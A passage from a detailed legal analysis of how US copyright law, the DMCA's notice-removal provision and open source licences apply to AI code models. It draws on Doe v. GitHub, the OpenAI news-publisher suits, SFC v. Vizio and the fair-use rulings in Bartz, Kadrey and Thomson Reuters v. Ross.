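Four organisations supported the developers in the appeal: the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers. Their members had good reason to worry about the identical-copy rule. Under it, a chatbot's output of most of an article with a few words changed would not have counted as unlawful removal. The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule, but the decision helps them little against chatbots, because a publisher still has to show that somebody removed the byline from an existing copy.

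The developers' best argument in reply was that they had alleged an affirmative act, not just a failure to mention somebody. They said the companies copied billions of lines of code, stripped the notices and then redistributed the code to millions of users. This is persuasive about training data but much less so about output, because the phrase "at the back-end" does not identify anything from which a notice was removed.

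One version of the back-end claim might still work. The developers had alleged that Copilot used to produce licence text and that the companies altered it to stop. If the companies used a filter that deletes a notice from the model's draft before the user sees it, then a copy with the notice briefly existed and software removed the notice. If they used further training, the model became less likely to write notices and no such copy existed. The user receives the same answer either way, so it is uncomfortable for liability to depend on an engineering choice that outsiders cannot see, although the statute regulates a particular act and the act differs between the two cases.

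The Ninth Circuit's reading of section 1202(b) is in some tension with the rest of copyright law, but the two are compatible. A model that writes out ring_buffer.c has copied it for the purposes of infringement, because it doesn't matter what process made the copy. For section 1202(b), the Ninth Circuit calls the same output a new work. Similarly, somebody who types out a poem from memory and leaves off the poet's name has reproduced the poem without removing anything from a copy of it, so the poet's remedy is to sue for infringement.

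That remedy works better for poets with publishers than for Varga, who has probably not registered her file and would have to prove actual loss on code she gives away. A claim under Section 1202(b) would have avoided both problems, but the ruling removes the part of that section that would have helped her most.

Bersh's reading would fill the gap. She points out that the provision was meant to bring copyright into the internet age by making users aware of the terms attached to a work, and a programmer who accepts Varga's code from Copilot does not know it has any. This is a strong argument about what the law ought to achieve for open source, but it stretches the word "remove", since Congress could have required distributors to include the information and did not. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the text better, and developers who want a duty to carry notices forward will probably have to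 get it from Congress.

### Varga's notice at each stage

The ruling shifts the focus in the Ninth Circuit from what a model writes to what people and software do with existing files.

| What happens to Varga's notice | Is it removal? | Main difficulty for her |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaning script deletes her comment before training | Probably, but the court left the question open | Showing that the company had reason to expect infringement |
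| Deduplication keeps a stranger's stripped copy and drops hers | The stranger removed it, and the company probably did not | Showing that the company knew about the stripped copy |
| The model generates her function without the comment | No, on the output theory that the court rejected | She would need separate facts that show removal |
| A filter deletes a notice from the model's draft | Arguably | Finding out that the filter exists |
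| A coding agent copies her file from her repository into a user's project and leaves out the comment | Probably, because an existing copy carried the notice | Deciding whose intention counts when software does the cutting |

The Copilot complaint described a tool that completes code from what it learned in training, but agents now routinely open other people's repositories and adapt the code they find. The Ninth Circuit's reason for rejecting the output theory does not apply to these agents, because they start from a file with a notice at the top. The agent's maker may say that it never intended to remove anything, and the user may say that she never saw the original. A court could accept both arguments, in which case nobody would be liable for the removal. A maker that knows its agent habitually drops headers and does nothing about it would be in a weaker position, particularly after *Stevens*,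 where the court treated a pattern of past conduct as relevant evidence.

### Removal during training in other courts

Claims about removing notices from training data have gone furthest in cases that news publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, where two judges of the same federal court disagreed about whether the publishers had been injured. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required a concrete harm with a close relationship to one that American courts traditionally recognise. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) remarks that very little about AI is "traditional", and concludes that section 1202 claims have succeeded or failed depending on how each court characterises the harm.

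Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news organisations that had published more than 400,000 articles between them, sued OpenAI under section 1202(b)(1) alone, as Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) describes. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case for lack of standing in November 2024. The publishers could not point to any article that ChatGPT had reproduced without its notice, and she did not think that using the articles in training was the sort of harm section 1202 exists to prevent. They also lacked standing to seek an injunction, because she saw only a remote chance that ChatGPT would repeat one of their articles out of everything in its training data.

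The Intercept, an investigative news site, made nearly the same claim before Judge Jed Rakoff and won the point. It alleged that OpenAI had prepared its data with Dragnet and Newspaper, two tools that extract the main text of a web page and omit details such as the author and the copyright notice. Judge Rakoff considered the right new but found that the injury implicated "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). He let the (b)(1) claim against OpenAI proceed and dismissed the (b)(3) claim, along with all the claims against Microsoft.

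The judges disagree about whether a stripped copy that never leaves the company hurts anyone. Judge McMahon's answer, that it does not, is attractive when no user will ever see the author's work. Judge Rakoff's fits the way copyright normally operates, since an owner can sue over an unauthorised copy without showing that anybody read it. His approach also helps developers in practice. Published papers on code datasets describe cleaning steps that delete copyright headers, so a developer may be able to use public documents to plead removal, much as The Intercept did, whereas she would struggle to plead that a particular user received her code.

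Judge Sidney Stein took over the combined cases against OpenAI. When Raw Story asked him in 2025 to reconsider the ruling that it lacked standing, it was the only publisher in those cases to have lost on that ground. He refused in June, and Raw Story appealed. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and IGN, had sued OpenAI that April, also alleging that the company had stripped copyright management information from its articles, and its suit joined the combined cases. Ziff Davis further claimed that OpenAI ignored the robots.txt files that websites use to turn crawlers away. That claim fell under section 1201, which covers bypassing access controls, and Judge Stein dismissed it in December 2025.

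The Second Circuit heard Raw Story's appeal on 18 March 2026 and appears not to have ruled yet. The publishers ask it to find that they alleged a traditional kind of harm or, failing that, to let them investigate whether OpenAI disseminated their articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World described the panel as sceptical of OpenAI. Keller (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* that one judge was surprised that the company's lawyer could not say whether its system had duplicated the articles. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to the result. A reversal would bring the New York cases into line with The Intercept's.

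The Ninth Circuit's finding on standing does not settle this dispute, because the developers' injury there was the risk that Copilot would hand out their code. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) recounts that, one day after the decision, Anthropic cited the court's ruling on removal to a California judge hearing a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, in support of its request to dismiss their section 1202 claim. The judge had set a hearing for 21 October. The ruling helps Anthropic a good deal against the publishers' complaint that Claude repeats lyrics without naming the songwriter, but it does not decide their complaint about notices that disappeared from the training data.

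Even a plaintiff with standing and proof of a cleaning script may fail on the second mental element. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from pirated books before training its Llama models on them. In March 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed, because it was reasonable to infer that Meta wanted to stop Llama from revealing what it had been trained on. In June he decided that Meta's training on the books was fair use on the evidence before him. He then ruled for Meta on the section 1202 claim, because if the copying was lawful, there was no infringement for the missing notices to conceal.

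On that reasoning, a developer who proves that a company deleted her notices can still lose if training on her code was fair use. She would then have to show that the deletion helped users infringe, which again raises the question of how often the model gives them enough of her code for infringement.

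## Whether an open source licence binds the trainer

The programmers suing over Copilot have only two claims left, both in contract, because the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim about missing notices. In the licence claim, against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, they allege that Copilot gives out their code without the attribution, copyright notices and licence text that their open source licences require. In the sale claim, against GitHub alone, they allege that the company broke its own terms of service by selling users' code through Copilot.

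### The two claims that survived

The sale claim depends on a sentence in GitHub's older terms, which stated that users did not grant the company the right to sell their content. Everyone who uploads code to GitHub has accepted its terms, so the developers can easily show that a contract exists. It is harder for them to show that GitHub sold their content. GitHub charges for a tool it built partly from Varga's file, but it can answer that nobody has bought the file itself. It can also argue that the sentence only limits what users permit and is not a promise by GitHub. GitHub's new terms of April 2026 probably don't excuse what it did before then.

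The licence claim faced its first challenge in 2023, when Judge Tigar found that the developers had identified clearly enough which contract terms they accused the companies of breaking, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft, GitHub dodge bulk of class action over AI copyright issues*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA CMI claims v. GitHub (PDF order)* (2024) notes that the companies did not ask him to dismiss either contract claim in the next round.

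OpenAI tried again in June 2024, arguing that breaking the terms of a copyright licence infringes copyright, so the developers should have sued for infringement. Judge Tigar replied that, even if the attribution terms were copyright "conditions", earlier cases did not rule out a contract claim (The Decoder summarises this part of the order). The developers could therefore choose which claim to bring.

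The same order limited the remedies the developers could seek. GitHub asked the judge to remove the requests for punitive damages and unjust enrichment, and he agreed. *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (Law360, 2024) quotes him as saying that the developers' claims "do not support the remedy they seek". The loss of punitive damages was predictable, because California does not allow them for an ordinary breach of contract. Losing unjust enrichment mattered more, because it would have let the developers claim part of what the companies earned from Copilot, which is much easier to measure than what a programmer loses when somebody reuses her free code without credit. The developers can still ask for compensation for their own losses and for an order that the companies comply with the licences.

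The appeal concerned only section 1202(b), so the contract claims stayed in the district court, which has not yet decided whether the companies broke a contract. The court took up these state-law claims because they accompanied a federal one, and a judge who has dismissed the federal claim may leave the rest to a state court. But a separate statute lets federal courts hear large class actions between parties from different states, which may keep the case with Judge Tigar.

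### Conditions and covenants

A condition limits the permission that a copyright owner gives, so anyone who copies the work without meeting the condition infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise by someone who has permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. The difference determines which law applies, what the owner must prove and what she can recover.

| | Copying in breach of a condition | Breach of a covenant |
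|---|---|---|
| Must the copier have agreed to anything? | No | Yes |
| Must the owner of an American work register it before suing? | Yes | No |
| What can the owner recover? | Her losses and the infringer's profits, or fixed statutory damages if she registered in time; often an order to stop | Her losses; sometimes an order to perform the promise |
| Is fair use a defence? | Yes | Not directly |

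The leading American case on open source conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that published DecoderPro, software for programming the chips in model locomotives, under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a competing product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of what it had changed. The trial judge thought that Jacobsen had given a broad permission, so Katzer had at most broken a contract. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met certain terms, and those words normally create a condition under California law. It also recognised that authors who charge nothing still benefit from such terms, because credit brings them users, reputation and improvements to the code.

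The Ninth Circuit limited this idea two years later in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* while the player was away. Blizzard, which made the game, banned such programs in its terms of use and argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The court held that the ban was a covenant. For a breach to be infringement, the copying must go beyond the licence, and the owner's complaint must concern one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A player who used Glider spoiled the game for others but did not interfere with any of those rights. The court observed that a software company could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

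On these tests, the notice term in Varga's MIT licence is probably a condition, because the permission is "subject to" it and it applies when somebody copies the code. The GPL's duty to supply source code is probably a condition too, since the licence permits distribution only on those terms. If Varga had added a ban on criticising her program, that would be a covenant at most. The Ninth Circuit also called attribution a condition in its *Doe* opinion, but only while describing open source licences in general.

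OpenAI's June 2024 argument was a plausible reading of the licences, and if it had succeeded, the company could have relied on fair use.

### Whether a trainer accepts the licence

Many open source lawyers long denied that the GPL is a contract. Eben Moglen, who was general counsel of the Free Software Foundation, described it as a one-sided permission, under which a user either stays within the terms or infringes copyright. On that view, a company that scrapes code without relying on the licence has made no contractual promise.

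American courts have been more willing to find a contract. Artifex, which makes the document software Ghostscript, offers it under the GPL to those who comply with its terms and sells a commercial licence to others. Hancom, a South Korean company, put Ghostscript into its office programs without complying with the GPL or buying a commercial licence. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California allowed a contract claim to proceed because Hancom had used Ghostscript and had publicly stated that it did so under the GPL. The companies settled later that year, so no jury decided the claim.

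Code model companies have been more careful than Hancom. OpenAI has consistently said that training is fair use, which needs no licence, so the developers cannot easily point to a statement that it accepted their terms. They have to argue that its conduct showed acceptance. Version 3 of the GPL helps a little, because it treats anyone who modifies or "propagates" the program as having accepted the licence. But it defines propagating as doing something that would infringe copyright without permission, and excludes running the program or changing a private copy. The MIT licence has no clause on acceptance.

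A trainer also needs notice of a licence's terms to be bound by them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms behind a link at the bottom of a web page, because nothing had prompted him to read them. Software that clones millions of repositories doesn't read their licences, but its operators know that many repositories have a LICENSE file and that the files differ. GitHub could hardly deny this, since it offers its users a menu of licences. This seems a stronger argument for notice than Barnes & Noble's.

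A trainer that checks licences may be easier to bind to them than one that ignores them. BigCode's exclusion of copyleft files from The Stack v2 suggests that it valued the permission in permissive licences and expected to rely on it. A developer could use that choice as evidence that BigCode accepted the MIT licence, including its notice term. A company that ignored licences altogether leaves no such evidence. It would be a poor result if the law discouraged trainers from checking licences, though a careful trainer is also less likely to be sued for infringement, because it has at least an arguable licence for most of what it copied.

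### Whether training or output breaks the terms

If there is a contract, the developers still have to identify a term that was broken. Their claim is weaker against training than against output, as their own lawyer partly conceded at a hearing. Cloning Varga's repository keeps her notice and complies with the MIT licence, but using a script to delete her opening comment breaches it on a literal reading. Neither act breaches the GPL, which does not restrict private copying. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) described the alleged breaches as reproducing code in Copilot's output without the notices and terms.

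A licence claim is stronger against a model's output than against its training. The Ninth Circuit did not settle such a claim, because its ruling depended on the words "remove or alter", which the MIT licence does not use. The licence requires its notice in every copy or substantial portion of the software, so a user who receives most of ring_buffer.c should also receive the notice. The companies will still quote the court's description of Copilot's output as "new works".

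The court will also have to decide how much code counts as a substantial portion. Varga's `rb_push`, a short function from a longer file, may not be enough, and a single line that any programmer would write surely isn't. Version 3 of the GPL ties its duties to acts that need copyright permission, so passages that copyright does not protect would fall outside it. A court would probably read the permissive licences in the same way, since their drafters are very unlikely to have meant to require a notice for a line like `i = (i + 1) % n`. The contract claim would therefore require much of the same filtering of unprotected code as an infringement claim.

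### What a developer loses

A contract claim in California also requires harm. Artifex sold commercial licences for the same program, and the judge later let it use their price to measure its loss. Varga sells nothing, so she has no such price. She could say, as Jacobsen did, that missing credit deprives her of reputation, users and contributions, but she would struggle to estimate the value of these losses for one function in one stranger's project.

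Another problem is that the named plaintiffs cannot easily show that Copilot has reproduced their code for anyone but themselves. California courts can award nominal damages for a breach that caused no measurable loss, but such an award would do little more than establish that the licence was breached.

An order to perform the contract would help most developers more than damages. A judge could, for example, require GitHub to show the notice whenever its reference feature finds a long match. But the judge would first have to find that money is an inadequate remedy, and be able to specify exactly what the company must do.

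### Whether copyright law displaces the claim

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts (overrides) any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit reasoned in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that contracts generally pass this test, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone.

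Other courts look at what the contract promises. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, sued Google for breaching the site's terms by showing Genius's transcriptions in search results. The Second Circuit held in 2022 that copyright law preempted the claim, because a promise not to reproduce the lyrics protected the same right as copyright. In 2024 a judge in the same federal district as the Copilot case similarly refused to let the social network X use its terms to stop a company from copying users' public posts.

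For open source, the answer may depend on which duty the developer wants to enforce. Copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a promise to supply it plainly goes beyond copyright. The judge in *Artifex* allowed the claim for roughly that reason, and two courts agreed in the Vizio litigation over the GPL. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) describes one of those two rulings.

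Whether copyright law preempts an attribution claim is a closer question. A developer can argue that copyright gives her no general right to credit for software, so the promise to name her is an extra element too. The companies can argue that her real complaint is that they copied her code without permission. Jacobsen's own case supports the companies. After he won his appeal, the trial judge dismissed his contract claim as preempted because it rested on the same rights to copy, distribute and adapt the files. That is one district judge's decision, and it is hard to reconcile with Judge Tigar's view that developers may choose between contract and copyright. Still, it concerned missing names and notices, so it resembles the Copilot claim more closely than either of the source code cases does.

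### Whether a model is a derivative work of GPL code

Copyleft has broader consequences, because the GPL can apply to a whole product. If Varga had chosen the GPL and a trained model is a work based on her program, anyone who distributes the model would have to license all of it under the GPL and supply its source. US law defines a derivative work as one based on existing works, including any form in which they may be "recast, transformed, or adapted".

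The argument for treating a model this way is easiest to see in an extreme case. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum trained a five-million-parameter model to memorise version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, from 1994, and released the weights under the MIT licence. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, the contributor called the model a compressed representation of the kernel and asked whether anyone could relicense Ghostscript's source code by dropping 5% of the files and compressing the rest. Nobody could, because archiving a program doesn't change who owns it, and it is hard to see why storing it in weights should.

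The toy model's weights, however, take up 20 MB at four bytes per parameter, several times as much as the kernel source it stores. A commercial model lacks this spare capacity and keeps little from most files. In the Ninth Circuit, a derivative work must incorporate protected material from the original in some concrete or permanent form (*Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo*, 1992). A programmer who learns C from the kernel and writes a text editor has not made a derivative of Linux, and a model that has kept only patterns of style and structure would be in a similar position.

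Both arguments can be right about different works in the same model. The forum contributor also posted an example of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, producing a file from the kernel's ext4 file system. If a model can do that without being given the file, its weights probably contain that file in some form, but that doesn't mean they contain Varga's. The Copyright Office takes this work-by-work approach, which seems the most sensible reading of the statute, but it works poorly for copyleft. One memorised GPL file could oblige a company to license an entire model under the GPL, while developers whose millions of other GPL files were not memorised would have no claim. A court might avoid that result by treating the memorised file as separate from the rest of the model, as the GPL does with unrelated programs stored on one disk. Weights are difficult to divide, though, because the model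 uses the same numbers to produce every answer.

Version 3 of the GPL defines a work "based on" the licensed program as the result of copying or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission. If training is fair use, it requires no such permission, so a company can argue that the model is not "based on" the program even if it contains traces of the code.

### Online services

Most of the strongest commercial models run only on their owners' servers, and the ordinary GPL does not require hosted services to share their source code, even when they run on GPL code. The Free Software Foundation knew about this gap when it wrote version 3 in 2007, and put the duty to offer source code to network users in the separate Affero GPL.

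The Affero GPL is therefore the copyleft licence that matters most to hosted models. To apply its network duty to a model, a court would have to accept the strained idea that training on Varga's program "modifies" it, and that a person chatting with the model is interacting with that program.

A company can also convey a model under version 3 of the GPL by giving the weights to another firm, even if it never releases them to the public. The licence makes an exception for a contractor who runs the program exclusively on the owner's behalf. That exception would probably cover a cloud provider that only hosts the model, but probably not a partner that takes a copy and builds its own product on it.

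### Complying with millions of licences

Suppose that a court decided the licences do bind a trainer. For permissive licences, the paperwork would be large but manageable. OpenAI collected code from 54 million repositories. If 20% of them had a licence, as in GitHub's 2015 count, and each notice with its licence text took about 1 KB, a file with all of them would come to

54,000,000 × 0.20 × 1 KB ≈ 10.8 GB.

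The largest StarCoder 2 model has 15 billion parameters, which take up 30 GB at two bytes each, so such a file could be distributed with the weights. Most of it would repeat the same few licence texts, and the names alone would need well under 1 GB. This might satisfy the letter of the MIT licence for the model. It would barely help Varga, whose name would be one of eleven million, because a user could not tell which of them wrote the function on the screen.

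Copyleft licences are harder to comply with, because some cannot be satisfied together. The Linux kernel uses version 2 of the GPL only, and versions 2 and 3 each require a combined work to carry that version's terms. If a model were based on both kernel code and version 3 code, nobody could distribute it lawfully unless one group of authors agreed. Unusual licences add to the difficulty. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites audits from 2022 and 2023 in which the security company Black Duck found that 31% of codebases did not contain standard licences.

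It is also unclear what the "source" of a model would be. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making modifications. Developers who adapt a model usually start from its weights, which suggests that publishing the weights is enough. But anyone who wanted to remove Varga's file or correct a fault in the data would need the training set and the training code, and the trainer often has no right to publish all of that data.

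The companies can cite these practical problems to argue that the licences' authors cannot have meant to cover training. Objectors can fairly answer that a company is not exempt just because it used more people's work than it can keep track of. It could have trained only on code whose terms it could meet.

### The user who ships the code

The trainer's defences do little for a programmer who puts a model's output into her product. Suppose a user named Priya receives most of Varga's file from a code model, without the comment, and ships it in a commercial app. She has copied and distributed the code herself. Copyright infringement does not depend on knowledge, so she can be liable even if she believed the model wrote the code from scratch. A ruling that training was fair use would not protect her, because her copy serves the same purpose as Varga's original.

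A contract claim against Priya would be weak because she never saw or accepted a licence. Unlike the trainer, who knew that licences existed but may not have needed permission, she needed permission without knowing it.

If the file was under the GPL, an infringement suit would not normally force Priya to publish her whole app, though this is a common fear. The court can order her to stop distributing Varga's code and to pay damages, and she can replace the code with her own. Version 3 of the GPL also permanently restores her permission if this is her first violation of that owner's licence and she corrects it within 30 days of receiving notice. She could comply by releasing the source, but a court could order that only if Varga had a contract to enforce.

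### Who may sue

Varga can sue for infringement if she, rather than her employer, owns the copyright, and for breach if she is a party to the licence. In a project with hundreds of contributors, each may own only the part they wrote, and few will want to pay for a lawsuit over missing credit.

*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* could widen the range of people who can enforce an open source licence. The Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television in 2018, found GPL software inside, and sued in California in October 2021 as a customer that had not received the source code. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, made partly for the benefit of the people who receive the software, so a buyer may enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. A speaker for the Conservancy explained in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit* that it wants the source code and is not asking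 for money.

Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence. Judge Josephine Staton sent it back in May 2022, as LWN reported in *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022). In December 2023 the state judge let the third-party theory go forward. Luis Villa, a lawyer who co-founded the open source company Tidelift, warned in *Vizio lawsuit part 2* (2024) that this might prove a Pyrrhic victory for the GPL, because a company that any customer can sue has a reason to avoid GPL code.

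The Conservancy also argues, more simply, that its televisions displayed an offer of source code, which its systems administrator, Paul Visscher, accepted by asking for the code. In a tentative ruling on 4 December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal agreed that this exchange had made a contract, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). She tentatively rejected the third-party theory, mainly on procedural grounds. In February 2026 she sent both questions to trial instead of finalising either view, because the parties disputed what the GPL's drafters intended and who had requested the code and when, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026).

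Vizio won one point in December 2025, when the judge held that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software on their devices. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that it had never argued for such a broad duty. A trial set for January 2026 did not go ahead because an older case took priority. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* (2026) gave 10 August as the new date for the jury trial, and no verdict appears to have been reported since.

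A win for the Conservancy would help in a copyleft case against a code model only if the GPL were first shown to bind the trainer. Vizio plainly needed the licence because it shipped the GPL programs themselves. If the GPL were shown to bind the trainer of a downloadable model, anyone who received the weights could demand the source without finding a copyright holder willing to sue. Permissive licences would help such a person much less, because they give recipients no right to source code.

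### What fair use would leave of the contract

A finding that training is fair use would defeat any infringement claim that a trainer breached a licence condition. The Copyright Act provides that fair use "is not an infringement", so a trainer whose use qualifies does not need the developer's permission, and the conditions attached to it do not matter.

People can agree by contract not to do things that copyright law would allow as fair use. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed it. If OpenAI had signed an agreement with Varga not to train on her code without crediting her, fair use would not be a defence to breaking that agreement.

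OpenAI did not sign the licences, so its acceptance would have to be inferred from its copying of the code. Copying is good evidence of acceptance only if it would be unlawful without the licence, so fair use weakens the inference. Version 3 of the GPL counts only acts that need permission as acceptance, and it acknowledges users' fair use rights. If training is fair use, developers who chose GPLv3 would probably lose their contract claim as well as their copyright claim. Developers who chose the MIT licence have a slightly better chance with a contract claim, because its text doesn't mention fair use.

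Of these claims, the sale claim is the least vulnerable to a fair use defence. GitHub has an agreement with its users, and if it promised not to sell their code, that promise binds it even if copyright law would have let a stranger train on the code. The licence claim over output is also partly independent of fair use, because a court could excuse the copying done in training and still find that a user received Varga's file without being shown the licence terms that applied to it.

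## Whether training on code is fair use

No US court appears to have decided whether training on open source code is fair use. The Copilot plaintiffs never claimed copyright infringement, so their case is unlikely to settle the question. The three American rulings on AI training that Contreras (2026) lists in *AI Copyright Litigation Update* concern books and legal summaries. Lawyers in a case about code would therefore argue from those rulings and from *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a Supreme Court decision about software that did not involve AI.

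### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors that courts must consider:

- **Purpose:** the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
- **Nature:** the nature of the copyrighted work.
- **Amount:** how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
- **Market effect:** the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

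Judges weigh the factors together, so a company can win on three of them and still lose the case. Fair use is a defence, so the company has to prove it.

Under the purpose factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith despite the portrait's new style, because her photograph and the portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince.

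### Google v. Oracle

Google wanted Java programmers to write apps for Android, its phone operating system, so it let them use many of the commands they already knew. Sun Microsystems had created Java, and Oracle later bought Sun. Each command has declaring code, which gives its name, its inputs and its place in the library, and implementing code, which does the work. Google copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code and wrote its own implementing code.

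In Varga's ring buffer, the line `int rb_push(struct ring *r, int v)` is declaring code, and everything between the braces is implementing code. Google copied the equivalent of that line and wrote a new body for it.

The Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two, assuming for the sake of argument that copyright protected the declaring code. On nature, it reasoned that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, because much of its value comes from the time programmers have spent learning it. On purpose, Google had used the code to build a new platform for smartphones. On amount, Google had taken a small part of Sun's library:

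11,500 ÷ 2,860,000 ≈ 0.4%

On market effect, the Court found that Android did not replace Sun's product and that Sun was poorly placed to succeed in smartphones. It also warned that enforcing the copyright would harm the public by making the declaring code "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs".

Code model companies can cite the Supreme Court's view in Google v. Oracle that functional code gets weaker protection, and its willingness to count public benefits. Developers can argue that Google wrote its own implementing code, whereas companies training models copy all of the code. Since the Court placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most programs, the body of `rb_push` should be better protected than its first line, which only declares the function.

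Publishers and novelists can argue that *Google v. Oracle* applies less to their work because it concerned functional code, but developers such as Varga cannot. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, told the judge hearing the combined cases against OpenAI that the decision and earlier ones on reverse engineering are distinguishable. The Second Circuit had similarly thought *Google v. Oracle* less applicable to art when it heard the Warhol dispute, because the decision was about functional code.

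### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, downloaded millions more from pirate sites, and kept the copies in a permanent library from which it chose training data for its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was "quintessentially transformative" and fair use, as was scanning the books Anthropic had bought, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

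The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Judge Alsup observed that they would have had a different case if it had. Programmers have more evidence that models give users copies of their work, so *Bartz* protects companies that build code models less than its result suggests.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he gave more weight to market effect. He thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would usually infringe, because the resulting model could "flood the market" with competing works and weaken the incentive to write. Meta won because the authors had barely made this argument and offered no useful evidence for it. The order binds only those thirteen authors, as the law firm McDermott pointed out.

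Judge Alsup had rejected the same argument about competition. According to PYMNTS, he compared it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates rivals. Judge Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like giving one person a product that can generate countless competing works. Chhabria's reply is persuasive about scale, but it does not settle whether copyright should protect an author from works that do not copy hers.

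The judges agreed that authors could not count the fees they might have charged for training licences as a market harm. The argument would be circular, because every author could win on market effect by pointing to the unpaid fee for the disputed use.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup treated building the library as a separate use that later training could not excuse, while Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their ultimate purpose, training. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that Anthropic faced liability for keeping pirated books, while the remaining claim against Meta did not depend merely on its use of pirate libraries. That claim was about distribution, since Meta had used file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it.

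Piracy matters less for open source code, because developers publish their code for others to copy. Even under Judge Alsup's approach, a company that kept a permanent archive of cloned repositories could rely on the licences, which permit such copies. The company would have more trouble with unlicensed projects, or with proprietary code leaked to a public repository.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

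On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The startup had built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with relevant passages from about ten million public-domain judicial opinions. The tool was not generative AI, because it wrote no text of its own.

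To train the tool, Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based many questions on headnotes from Westlaw, a rival research service that Thomson Reuters owns. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one legal point in an opinion. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question.

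Judge Stephanos Bibas at first declined to rule for Thomson Reuters on fair use, but changed his mind in February 2025 (Bibas, 2025). He compared the drafters' questions with 2,830 headnotes and the opinions they summarised, and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that the drafters had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

He then held that the copying was not fair use. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that two factors decided the case, purpose and market effect, and that both favoured Thomson Reuters. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that he thought Ross had harmed both the legal research market and a potential market for data to train legal AI. The California judges rejected the second kind of harm four months later.

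The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). In an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves, the court held that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. It found Ross's use unfair because the company had used them for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. The evidence of competition was strong, as Ross had run advertisements comparing the two products, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

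The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and noted that it did not involve generative AI. A company that trains a code model can also argue that its product does far more than any one repository. But Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote. This weakens OpenAI's 2019 argument that copying for training does not harm authors because only software processes the copies.

The four decisions came out as follows. The *Bartz* column covers only training, and the *Ross* column gives the district judge's findings.

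| Factor | *Google v. Oracle* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
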